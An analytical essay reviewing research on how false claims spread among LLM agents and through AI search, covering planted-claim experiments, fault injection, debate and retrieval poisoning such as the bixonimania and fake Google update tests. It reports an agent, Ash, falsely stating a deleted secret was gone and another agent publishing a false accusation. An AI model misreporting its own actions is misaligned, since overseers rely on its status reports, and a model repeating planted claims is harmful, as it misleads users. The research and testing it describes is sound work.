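An error can also meet the condition and still barely spread. When Xie and colleagues ran four agents connected in a star with the strictest version of their message checks, the fitted values implied growth of about 7% per round. Final coverage was only 4%, because growth that slow adds little in a short task. The paper describes its risk indicator, βρ(A)/δ, as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

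The model's close fit to the data is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose two parameters for each topology to match four points on a rising curve. They also started every agent at the same adoption probability, equal to the coverage observed after the first round. In a chain, this gives agents near the far end some probability of having adopted the claim before it could have reached them.

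The fitted β also varies from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, possibly because a single message counts for less when an agent reads four others. If β measured only how readily agents pass something on, it should not depend so much on how they are connected. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of false claims with actual content, the typical error in predicted coverage was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword.

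### A false claim in six frameworks

The main measurements of adoption use a false claim. Xie and colleagues wrote a plausible but outdated notice saying that a data source had moved, and gave it to one agent in each group. They built the groups with six popular frameworks for multi-agent software. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged their agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI in a star, and AutoGen and CAMEL in a mesh. Each group had three or four agents, with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer.

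In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, final adoption averaged 89.2%. In the chains, agents adopted the claim one at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped as soon as the hub repeated the claim to the workers, and in the meshes, nearly every agent had adopted it within three steps. Some groups included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the claim.

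In the star networks, a claim that started at the hub reached 100% in both frameworks, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The model predicts that the hub is the most dangerous place for an error to start, but it underestimates the difference. In the model, an error's early growth is proportional to the weight of the agent where it starts, which is calculated from the adjacency matrix. In a star of four agents, the hub's weight is √3, or about 1.7, times a worker's, whereas the measured ratios were about 10 for LangGraph and 6 for CrewAI. The model also uses the same β for messages in both directions, although workers probably treat the hub's messages as instructions, while the hub treats theirs as reports that it can accept or ignore.

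If the low figures for workers are shares of agents, as in the main experiment, a single worker that adopted the claim would already make up 25% of a four-agent group. An average of 9.7% would then mean that in many runs the worker never repeated the claim. This could easily happen in LangGraph, where the hub chooses which worker acts next and may never pick that one.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct over time, which they call consensus inertia. They introduced a correction at different steps and counted the "polluted rounds" of erroneous context that had built up before it. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A later correction has more to undo, such as the margin and the trend that other agents derived from a wrong revenue figure. But the count covers only what happened before the correction, so it would rise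 with time even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones. Showing that agents resist late corrections more would require measuring how often corrections succeed.

### How much depends on the way a claim enters

The near-total adoption in these experiments needs qualifying, because the researchers put the false notice in the system-level instructions of the agent through which it entered the group. These instructions define an agent's job, and the agent has good reason to treat them as true. An agent that repeats a false statement from its instructions is not hallucinating, and it has little reason to drop the statement later.

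The other agents received the claim through ordinary messages, so the results show how a group can follow one member that keeps asserting something false, but not how often a group would follow an agent that made a passing mistake.

A separate experiment in the same paper produced very different results. The researchers inserted bare false claims as messages and checked whether they affected the group's final product. The tasks were data analysis, multi-step mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework and task type. In most combinations, the claim almost never reached the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on the mathematics tasks, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. MetaGPT on data analysis and LangGraph on mathematics had the next-highest rate, 11.7%.

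Agents in all six frameworks adopted the false claims much more often when the claims sounded authoritative, though the increase was much smaller in CrewAI than in the others.

The two experiments differed in their claims and outcomes as well as in placement, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of placement. One counted agents that had adopted the claim at any point in the group, and the other counted only finished products. Still, the difference in results is too large to ignore. The 100% figures apply to a claim with an unusually strong source, and quoting them as the rate at which agents spread ordinary hallucinations misreads the study.

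A real hallucination probably falls between the two cases, with less authority than a system instruction but more relevance to the task than a stray sentence. The false revenue figure appears where the analyst agent expects one, in the usual format, from the agent responsible for supplying it. Planted errors took the same form in Singh and Pawar's unchecked financial pipeline, where their survival rate was 60.7%. That rate is therefore a closer guide to the company report than either 0% or 100%, though it comes from one chain and one kind of error.

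### Whether more links mean more spread

More connections between agents give errors more ways to spread, but they also let agents compare more answers. Niu and colleagues calculate when a group can have enough connections to be accurate without having so many that errors multiply.

In their example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right about a question, and each takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of the agents it hears from. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs to hear from 16 others. The links that carry correct answers can also carry a false claim. Suppose each link exposes the agent receiving it to the claim 0.12 times on average over the whole period in which the sender repeats it. If an exposed agent adopts the claim a third of the time, each adopter creates 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 new ones, and the error tends to die out. If an exposed agent adopts it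 two-thirds of the time, the number rises to 1.28, and no arrangement of links can meet the accuracy target without letting errors grow.

This calculation assumes that the agents' answers are independent. With correlated errors, extra links would bring less accuracy for the same risk of spread.

The result also depends on whether an agent's existing links weaken when it gains a new one. If every link keeps its full strength, more links mean more spread. If an agent has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, each link weakens as others are added, and the threshold does not depend on the number of links. Xie and colleagues found a lower β in their mesh, as one would expect if links weaken in roughly this way, but this does not prove that they do.

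Chance also matters, especially in small groups. Niu and colleagues simulated groups of 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each adopter created an average of 0.64 new ones, and in 19.6% when the average was 1.2, which is above the threshold. Even then, most errors died out because the first few agents to hear the claim happened not to pass it on.

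Niu and colleagues then tested six copies of a real model, Grok 4.3, on 36 invented questions with two possible answers. When an agent with a wrong claim had two neighbours, an average of 0.67 of them adopted the claim in the first round. The average rose to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five, so the share that adopted the claim was one-third in each case. Extra links therefore spread the error by exposing more agents to it, not by making each agent more likely to accept it.

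On 12 of the questions, the researchers followed the claim until it stopped spreading. By then, 20% of the other agents had adopted it in groups where each agent had two neighbours, and 33% in groups where each had four or five. This is a small test of one model, but it shows that even a fully connected group does not always reach the complete adoption that Xie and colleagues observed.

### Minor errors among live agents

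The experiments so far used short tasks and planted claims. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for two weeks, each with its own email account, lasting memory, and control of a computer. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from China's Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to people and to one another on the chat platform Discord, while twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses.

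Shapira and colleagues conclude that individual failures compound when agents interact, and they refer to minor errors escalating into catastrophic system failures. Their case studies show that such escalation can happen, but not how often, because the researchers set out to find failures rather than estimate their frequency. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and many of the worst outcomes came from a researcher pressing a single agent. Only a few episodes provide evidence that a mistake grew by passing from one agent to another.

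In the most striking case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent named Ash, asked it to keep the secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email setup, then reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner could no longer use the agent's email. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it, and Ash published its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

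A day later, the team heard that an agent from outside the laboratory had put Ash on a list of "arrests". It accused Ash of credential theft, saying Ash had "accessed and deleted confidential information" without authorisation. In fact, the researcher had volunteered the password and requested the deletion, and the information was still there. The study does not establish what the accusing agent had read, but Ash's post is the obvious source. If so, a false report about one email had become a public accusation of a crime within two days, and the second agent had added a falsehood of its own.

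Shapira and colleagues regard false status reports as a distinctive danger of agents, because people or programs may rely on them in later decisions. A wrong answer about history can have no effect outside the chat, but "The message has been deleted" is a claim about the system the agent is working in, and another agent may take its next step assuming it is true.

Sharing a channel can also produce errors that a lone agent would not make. When a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with an agent called Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It then began needlessly posting its source code in public to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash did not adopt the mistake and described it correctly, but did not step in. Flux resolved the confusion without help after about six minutes.

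Agreement between the agents was sometimes weaker evidence than it seemed. In one case, two agents named Doug and Mira had to judge whether their owner still controlled his Discord account. Both relied on confirmation from that account, and each treated the other's agreement as further reassurance. They reached the right conclusion, but anyone who had taken over the account would have given them the same confirmation.

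The same two agents also showed how an error can stop at a handoff. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher prompted him to teach Mira the method. He wrongly assumed that her computer was set up like his. Mira tried his instructions and got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. She noticed that this was too small for a paper, looked inside and found a page asking for proof that the visitor was human. Doug then suggested another address, which worked. His mistake went no further because Mira could check his instructions against the file she had downloaded.

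## When later agents correct errors and when they do not

Mira caught Doug's mistake, and there is good reason to expect a second agent to catch some of a first agent's errors, because judging a statement is usually easier than producing a true one. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could often recognise their own false claims in a new session. If every agent in a line removes some of the errors it receives and adds few of its own, the work should improve as it moves along. But the reviewer at the end of Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline made little difference.

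Jamshidi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for improvement. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They gave each of the 1,250 responses a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. But factual accuracy, meaning agreement with a set of verified facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. They conclude that passing work between agents suppresses hallucinations but loses some correct detail.

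### Position or model

The three models in the chains were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The third agent's average score was 0.272413, the same as LLaMA's average over the whole experiment. GPT-5.3's overall average, 0.417564, was exactly the mean of the two first-agent scores. The only plausible explanation is that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third.

The main result therefore does not separate the effects of the three positions from differences between the three models. If LLaMA's answers tend to score lower regardless of position, the same decline would appear even if no agent had read another's work.

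Jamshidi and colleagues also tried the three models in all six possible orders, which helps to separate the two explanations.

| Last model in the chain | Final scores (two orders) | Average score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.295 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.332 | 0.790 |

GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first and 0.332 when it went last. The model is the same in both cases, so this drop of 0.086 is a better estimate of what an agent gains from reading earlier answers. Ending with LLaMA instead of GPT-5.3 lowers the score by another 0.065, so the 0.086 drop is a little over half of the original decline.

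GPT-5.3's accuracy was nearly the same in the first position (0.792) as in the last (0.790), so the apparent trade-off, in which fewer hallucinations came with fewer facts, was mostly a difference between GPT-5.3 and LLaMA.

These estimates are rough. The table of orders gives no run counts or margins of error, and the order used in the main runs scores 0.263 there instead of 0.272. The paper also lacks an obvious control, LLaMA answering alone. It compares its chain with a single agent, but that agent's score and accuracy match GPT-5.3's, so the comparison has the same flaw. The design also lists chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but the paper reports no separate results for them. Those results would have been most useful for the planted errors, because they would show whether agents repaired a known falsehood or just wrote in a way that scored better.

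### What the score counts

A falling score is only as informative as the formula behind it. The final score is a weighted average of two parts, one from comparing claims with reference facts and one from a language model acting as judge. The comparison part gives each claim

r = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

where s is the claim's similarity to the nearest reference fact, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts.

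A claim that matches a reference fact perfectly still cannot score zero. For such a claim, s is 1, so the first term vanishes and r becomes λψ/(1 + λ). The formula for ψ uses a sigmoid, a function whose output is always above 0, and gives 0.5 for a claim unrelated to any pattern. If λ were 1, r would be 0.25 for that claim. The paper doesn't give the value of λ. If it were 0, the comparison part could reach zero, but the judge's part also goes through a sigmoid and always carries some weight, so the total score would still be above zero.

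An earlier formula in the paper has the same property. It turns a claim's similarities to all the reference facts into probabilities, then measures how far these are from complete certainty about the best match. If a claim exactly matches one of ten reference facts and has no similarity to the other nine, the formula gives the matching fact a probability of only 23%. With base-2 logarithms, which make the scale run from 0 to 1, the claim's score is 0.57.

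A score of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false. The floor also makes the ratio of the last score to the first, 0.64, hard to interpret. If perfectly grounded text scored 0.20, the part of the score above that floor would have fallen from 0.222 to 0.072, a drop of about two-thirds instead of one-third. In this respect the formula may understate the improvement.

Other features could exaggerate it. Similarity measures closeness of meaning, and a claim can get closer to a reference fact by becoming shorter or more conventional without becoming truer. The measure may also miss small errors that matter. "Revenue was €408 million" and "revenue was €480 million" are nearly the same sentence, so the comparison part would probably score the misread figure as well grounded.

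### Corrected, softened or removed

Agents can also improve a response's score by leaving out claims, because the score is the average over all the claims in the response. A response with claims scoring 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 averages 0.35. If the next agent drops the last claim and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.2.

Removing a false claim helps the reader, even though it supplies no correct answer. But a true claim can also score badly if the reference list omits it, and removing that claim improves the score while making the response less informative.

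Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive responses to see what happened to them.

| Outcome for the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Preserved as a hallucination | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
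| Overcorrected | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

"Overcorrected" claims were true until a later agent distorted them, removed them unnecessarily or left them unsupported. The paper counts both corrected and weakened claims as improved, for a total of 54.6%. But a weakened hallucination is still in the text, where the next agent can adopt it. Preserved, weakened and amplified claims all survived in some form and together make up 48.0%, compared with 35.2% that an agent corrected.

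It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all claims, because the categories add up to 100% and none of them covers true claims that stayed true, which must have been common. They aren't shares of false claims alone either, because they include overcorrected claims. Real corrections still outnumbered deletions by about three to one, so deletion alone doesn't account for the improvement.

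### What the 17-fold figure measures

The number people most often quote for the opposite view is 17.2, supposedly the factor by which errors grow when agents work together without supervision. It comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. It tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest of these nine, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

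The four teams differed in which agents could communicate with each other. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs. Centralised agents reported only to an orchestrator. Decentralised agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some messages between peers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues define two "error amplification" factors. The task-level factor is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation comes from coordination failures. The 17.2 is a trace-level factor. The table compares it with the paper's average success rates, from which one can calculate how often each team failed relative to a single agent.

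| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent. They could not have failed 17 times as often, because the single agent failed on more than half the tasks. Decentralised teams had the second-highest trace-level factor but solved the most tasks. The paper puts the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3, a little higher than these averages imply.

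The figure also can't show false claims spreading from agent to agent, since independent agents never read one another's messages. The paper attributes the figure to "unchecked error propagation", but here that can only mean that an agent's mistake goes straight into the combined output. The paper also reports a coordination failure rate of 0% for independent teams, so it is hard to see how coordination failures could have caused so much extra work.

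*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats 17.2 and 4.4 as error-amplification factors, alongside a theorem that gives reason to doubt them. If n agents each do one subtask with error rate p, and any error spoils the result, the clean-run formula gives a failure rate of 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is never more than np, so a team can fail at most n times as often as one of its members. The main experiments of Kim, Gu and colleagues used teams of up to four agents, so a factor of 17.2 is more than four times the maximum.

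In the paper's own statistical model, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success after controlling for other features of the teams (p = 0.658). One interaction, between the factor and the single agent's success rate, was significant only before correction for the number of effects tested. The model also used the same value of the factor for every task an arrangement attempted, so the factor took only five values.

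### Whether supervision reduces errors

In the same study, the three kinds of team whose members could check one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. An orchestrator was best at catching omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established. Their rate was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. The orchestrator helped less with numerical errors, which fell from 23.2% to 18.3%. Hybrid teams had a higher rate of numerical errors, 26.4%, because rounding errors carried over from one agent to the next.

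Fewer factual errors didn't lead to many more completed tasks. Teams and single agents had matched token budgets, so a team that used tokens on messages and checking had fewer left for the work. The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In PlanCraft, a planning test set in Minecraft, a centralised team succeeded only 28.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a single agent.

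On the financial task, independent teams also did much better than a single agent, with success rates of roughly 55%, even though they had no checks between agents. About 70% of the gain seen with an orchestrator therefore came from dividing up the research rather than from the orchestrator's checks. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings, and their findings were useful even when nobody compared them.

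The PlanCraft result does not show that errors spread, either. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on discussion that the task hardly needed.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested correction more directly by planting 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems. To imitate a hallucination, a second model intercepted an agent's output and replaced a verified fact with a plausible false one, removed a word such as "likely", or added an invented step of reasoning. Other faults deleted part of an agent's memory, gave it contradictory instructions or routed its messages in a loop.

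The systems differed in whether an agent could send work back. In a linear design, an agent that notices a problem can only repair it or pass it on. In an iterative one, it can return the work to the agent responsible. Jia and colleagues report that iterative designs neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused linear ones to collapse. That percentage covers all kinds of fault, so it isn't a correction rate for hallucinations. Still, the finding qualifies the warning drawn from epidemic models that loops let a false claim return to an agent that has dropped it, because a correction can travel along the same loop.

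### Why failed groups don't correct themselves

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at what went wrong in ordinary runs. They collected 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Six experts read 150 of the records closely and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, which a language model then used to label the full collection.

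The list covers flaws in a system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. Repeating completed steps was the most common failure in the design category, at 15.7% of all recorded failures. Failing to recognise that a task was finished accounted for 12.4%, and disobeying the task's instructions for 11.8%.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists figures for the other two categories and presents them as results from its own agents. But its design figures are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, and its figures for the three categories add up to exactly 100%, so they probably all describe the earlier data. If so, an agent wrongly approved faulty work in 9.1% of recorded failures and checked too little or not at all in 8.2%. An agent ignored another's input in only 1.9% and withheld information in 0.8%.

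If these figures are right, groups fail to correct themselves mainly because nobody finds the error, and only rarely because someone finds it and the others ignore it. But in a comparison with human experts, the labelling model missed 23% of the failures, and about 17% of the ones it reported were wrong.

The failure rates of 41% to 86.7% do not measure how often hallucinations spread. Cemri and colleagues deliberately focused on problems that better system design could fix and did not give hallucination its own category. Most of the records also came from models as old as GPT-4o. Some multi-agent failures have nothing to do with false information. *MASLab* (2025) found that when the AgentVerse framework ran on a small model, 57% of its failures on a mathematics test were answers in the wrong format.

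### Whether debate helps

Debate is the best-known method for getting models to correct one another. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own, usually over several rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues made the original case for debate in their 2023 paper *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Du also co-wrote the scaling study, which describes the benefits of debate as dependent on the task.

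Voting is the fair comparison for debate because both use several answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite an early test by Smit and colleagues, also from 2023, which found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a voting method in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often gain little over generating several answers and choosing the best.

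A small calculation shows why voting is hard to beat. Suppose three models each have a probability q of being right, independently of one another. If they all agree, debate changes nothing. If they split two to one, voting follows the pair. Let a be the chance that a lone wrong model persuades two right ones, and b the chance that a lone right model persuades two wrong ones. Then

accuracy after debate = accuracy of voting − 3q²(1 − q)a + 3q(1 − q)²b

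so debate beats voting only if

b/a > q/(1 − q)

With q at 70%, voting is right 78% of the time. If a lone dissenter wins 20% of the time whether it is right or wrong, debate lowers accuracy to 73%. Debate does better than voting only if a lone right model wins more than 2.3 times as often as a lone wrong one. With q at 90%, it has to win more than nine times as often, because lone dissenters are more often wrong when models are more accurate, so listening to them does more harm.

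Debate can meet this condition when the right answer comes with a proof the other models can follow. With q at 70%, if a lone right model wins half the time and a lone wrong one wins only 10% of the time, debate raises accuracy from 78% to 83%. For recall questions, such as somebody's birthday, a wrong date can sound as convincing as the right one, and voting is likely to do better. Neither method helps much if correlated errors lead all three models to the same wrong answer.

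Recent evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams that debated solved 47.7% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Relative to the single agent, they did 9% better in web research and 5% worse in software repair. None of the teams voted without debating first, so the study can't show what the discussion itself added.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimating a probability criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another case, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single examples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies many more discussions, but only ones that ended in a wrong answer, so it can show how debate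 fails but not how often.

### What a later agent needs

A later agent benefits most from evidence that the earlier one lacked or misread. The models in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received no new documents, but each had learned about photosynthesis and the Roman Empire in training, so it could compare an earlier answer with its own knowledge. A model could not check an unpublished revenue figure this way. Even on these familiar topics, a single model with retrieved documents had the highest factual accuracy, 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the three-agent chain. The single model's hallucination score, given as 0.333 in one table and 0.352 in another, was worse than the chain's.

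An agent with no evidence of its own can make an error worse by adding confidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found anything substantial.

The evidence that the later agent should be a different model is weaker. In one comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, a model revising its own answer scored 0.371, while GPT-5.3 averaged a better 0.332 after two other models had answered. That suggests some benefit from variety, although the paper doesn't name the model that revised its own work. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger member. A second model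 may have different blind spots, but if it is also weaker, it can easily make the team's results worse overall.

A later agent must also be free to reject what it receives. *MAS-FIRE* includes a fault called blind trust, which adds an instruction to accept everything from a particular agent as absolute truth, disabling any ability the receiving agent has to notice mistakes. Jia and colleagues found that more advanced models reasoned better about faulty content but were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly. Upgrading the editor agent would therefore help little if its instructions told it to treat the analyst's figures as final.

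Whether a later agent corrects an error depends on its authority as well as its permission to do so. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, Cemri and colleagues saw an agent in a junior role end a discussion before the agent acting as chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say reportedly raised the task completion rate by 9.4%.

Correction is much easier when an agent can test an answer for itself. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents weight one another's messages by confidence. It reports strong results in mathematical reasoning and safety assessment even when 85.7% of the agents, or six in seven, were faulty. A simple majority vote would have failed whenever the faulty agents agreed, so the remaining agent could prevail only if the system considered more than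 how many agents gave each answer.

A mathematical answer contains much of what an agent needs to check it, but an editor checking the company report needs the filing as well. The editor also needs to be able to send the draft back when it doesn't match the filing.

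## How errors persist in web pages, software, memory and training data

An editor agent can send a draft back only while the pipeline is running. Once the company report is on the web with the wrong revenue of €408 million, the error remains even if the agents that made it stop running. Programs and people unknown to the pipeline's developers can read the page, so nobody knows whom to send a correction to. Next year, the research agent may even search for the company's past revenue and find its own mistake on a page that shows a publication date and looks like an outside source.

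How fast an error spreads depends on where it is stored. A search tool can fetch a web page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, sometimes within a day. A note in an agent's memory has no effect until the next session. A page in a training collection has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it. The model may then repeat the claim without looking anything up. Search Engine Journal (2026) argues that people have worried mostly about training, which is a slow route, while errors already spread through retrieval "at the speed of a crawl".

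Corrections also reach some systems faster than others. Deleting the report will eventually remove it from search results, but the agent's notes will still contain the figure, and so will any model that has learned it.

### An update that Google never released

In September 2025, Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing agency Amsive, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the latest news in her field. *The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026) recounts that the answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a change to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew at once that this was wrong, because Google had not named its core updates for years and already used the name "Perspectives" for a feature of its results page. Perplexity's two cited sources were posts on marketing agencies' blogs that Ray judged to be AI-generated.

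Perplexity's chief executive saw Ray's public complaint and alerted the company's head of search. But other companies' systems could still find the same pages. In 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI search products were still explaining how the update had changed rankings, although further questioning could get a model to say that the update had never happened.

This case probably began as a hallucination, but nobody has traced the first page. Ray's "working theory" is that an AI makes up a detail in one article, other sites' automated pipelines copy it, and the copies then serve as citations. A person could also have made up the update to attract readers. The last step, from the blog posts to Perplexity's answer, is the best documented.

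Ray also suggests that a search system will treat a claim as fact if it finds enough citations, and her later test shows that one may be enough. In January 2026, she deliberately published an AI-written article about another fake Google update, which the company had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, were presenting the update as real, with Ray's site as the only source. The summary also connected the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article when she learned that feeds and other sites were spreading it, but this could not remove their copies.

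### The hot-dog champion

Ray's site was well known in her field, which might have helped the fake story. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried the same thing in February 2026 on a personal site with little traffic. His post ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Google and ChatGPT repeated the post's claims, though Ray notes that Anthropic's Claude did not.

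In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a second planted story about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for it during the conversation and got an AI Overview naming two of the invented officers. Germain also says that a rival, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article placing herself first at a later hot-dog contest but failed to displace him. He suspects that his BBC article gave his story an advantage because it repeated the details, even though it said they were false. If he is right, a correction can help an error persist by adding another prominent page that mentions it.

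Google replied that such examples involve "data voids", subjects on which few pages exist, and searches that people would not normally make. That is a fair response to the hot dog example, but many hallucinations create their own data voids. If a model gets a real company's revenue wrong, a search can still find the filing. If it invents an update, a search won't find an accurate page about it, because nobody reports that something didn't happen until the false story has spread. Retrieval should therefore be better at correcting false details about real things than at exposing things that don't exist.

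Planted stories also have commercial uses. Germain said that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a company's own blog post ranking itself first. But Search Engine Journal, describing what appears to be the same study by the search-software company Ahrefs, reported that lists of the "best" products of any kind made up nearly 44% of the page types ChatGPT cited, and that only some of those lists came from companies that ranked themselves first.

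### An invented disease in a medical journal

Bixonimania was also a deliberate test. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented this eye condition, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two preprints, papers posted without peer review. They left many clues that the work was fake, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser", acknowledgements thanking colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and a statement in at least one paper that it was entirely made up.

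In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions about eyelid colour that did not mention the disease.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how material on the web ends up in language models, but the dates suggest that the chatbots more likely retrieved the claim than learned it in training. They were repeating it within weeks or months of its first appearance. The more impressive of the two preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), claimed to report a clinical trial, but it was not posted until 6 May, after the chatbots had started repeating the claim. If they were relying on the earlier posts, their answers matched their sources but were still false.

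The fake trial shows how an error can look more credible in an extract. The abstract of *Bixonimania* opens like an ordinary medical paper, with fifty participants and an exposure group that received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks. A system that retrieved only this passage would miss the paper's admission that everything was invented. The passage still contains one clue, since it gives the wavelength of the "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light.

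The claim then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus that November. It called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cited the fake trial. The preprint's abstract had said only that the link was "hypothesized".

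The false claim about bixonimania fitted in well there. It came just after a discussion of screens, and patients with severe darkening reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. The patient data were not a test of whether the disease existed. It isn't known whether the authors found the preprint through an AI tool or an ordinary search.

Cureus retracted the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the fake trial in April, almost two years after posting it. After the journal Nature reported on the experiment, the publicity filled the data void with accurate pages, and several chatbots began to give correct answers.

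### How often AI Overviews are wrong

These cases don't show how often AI search gives false answers. The best-known estimate comes from tests that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, reported in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a Times article republished by the Miami Herald. Oumi used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to Gemini 3.

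The article concludes that Google, which handles more than five trillion searches a year, gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for.

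Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. It could do this for 1,609 searches with Gemini 3, and it compared the two models on the same 158 searches.

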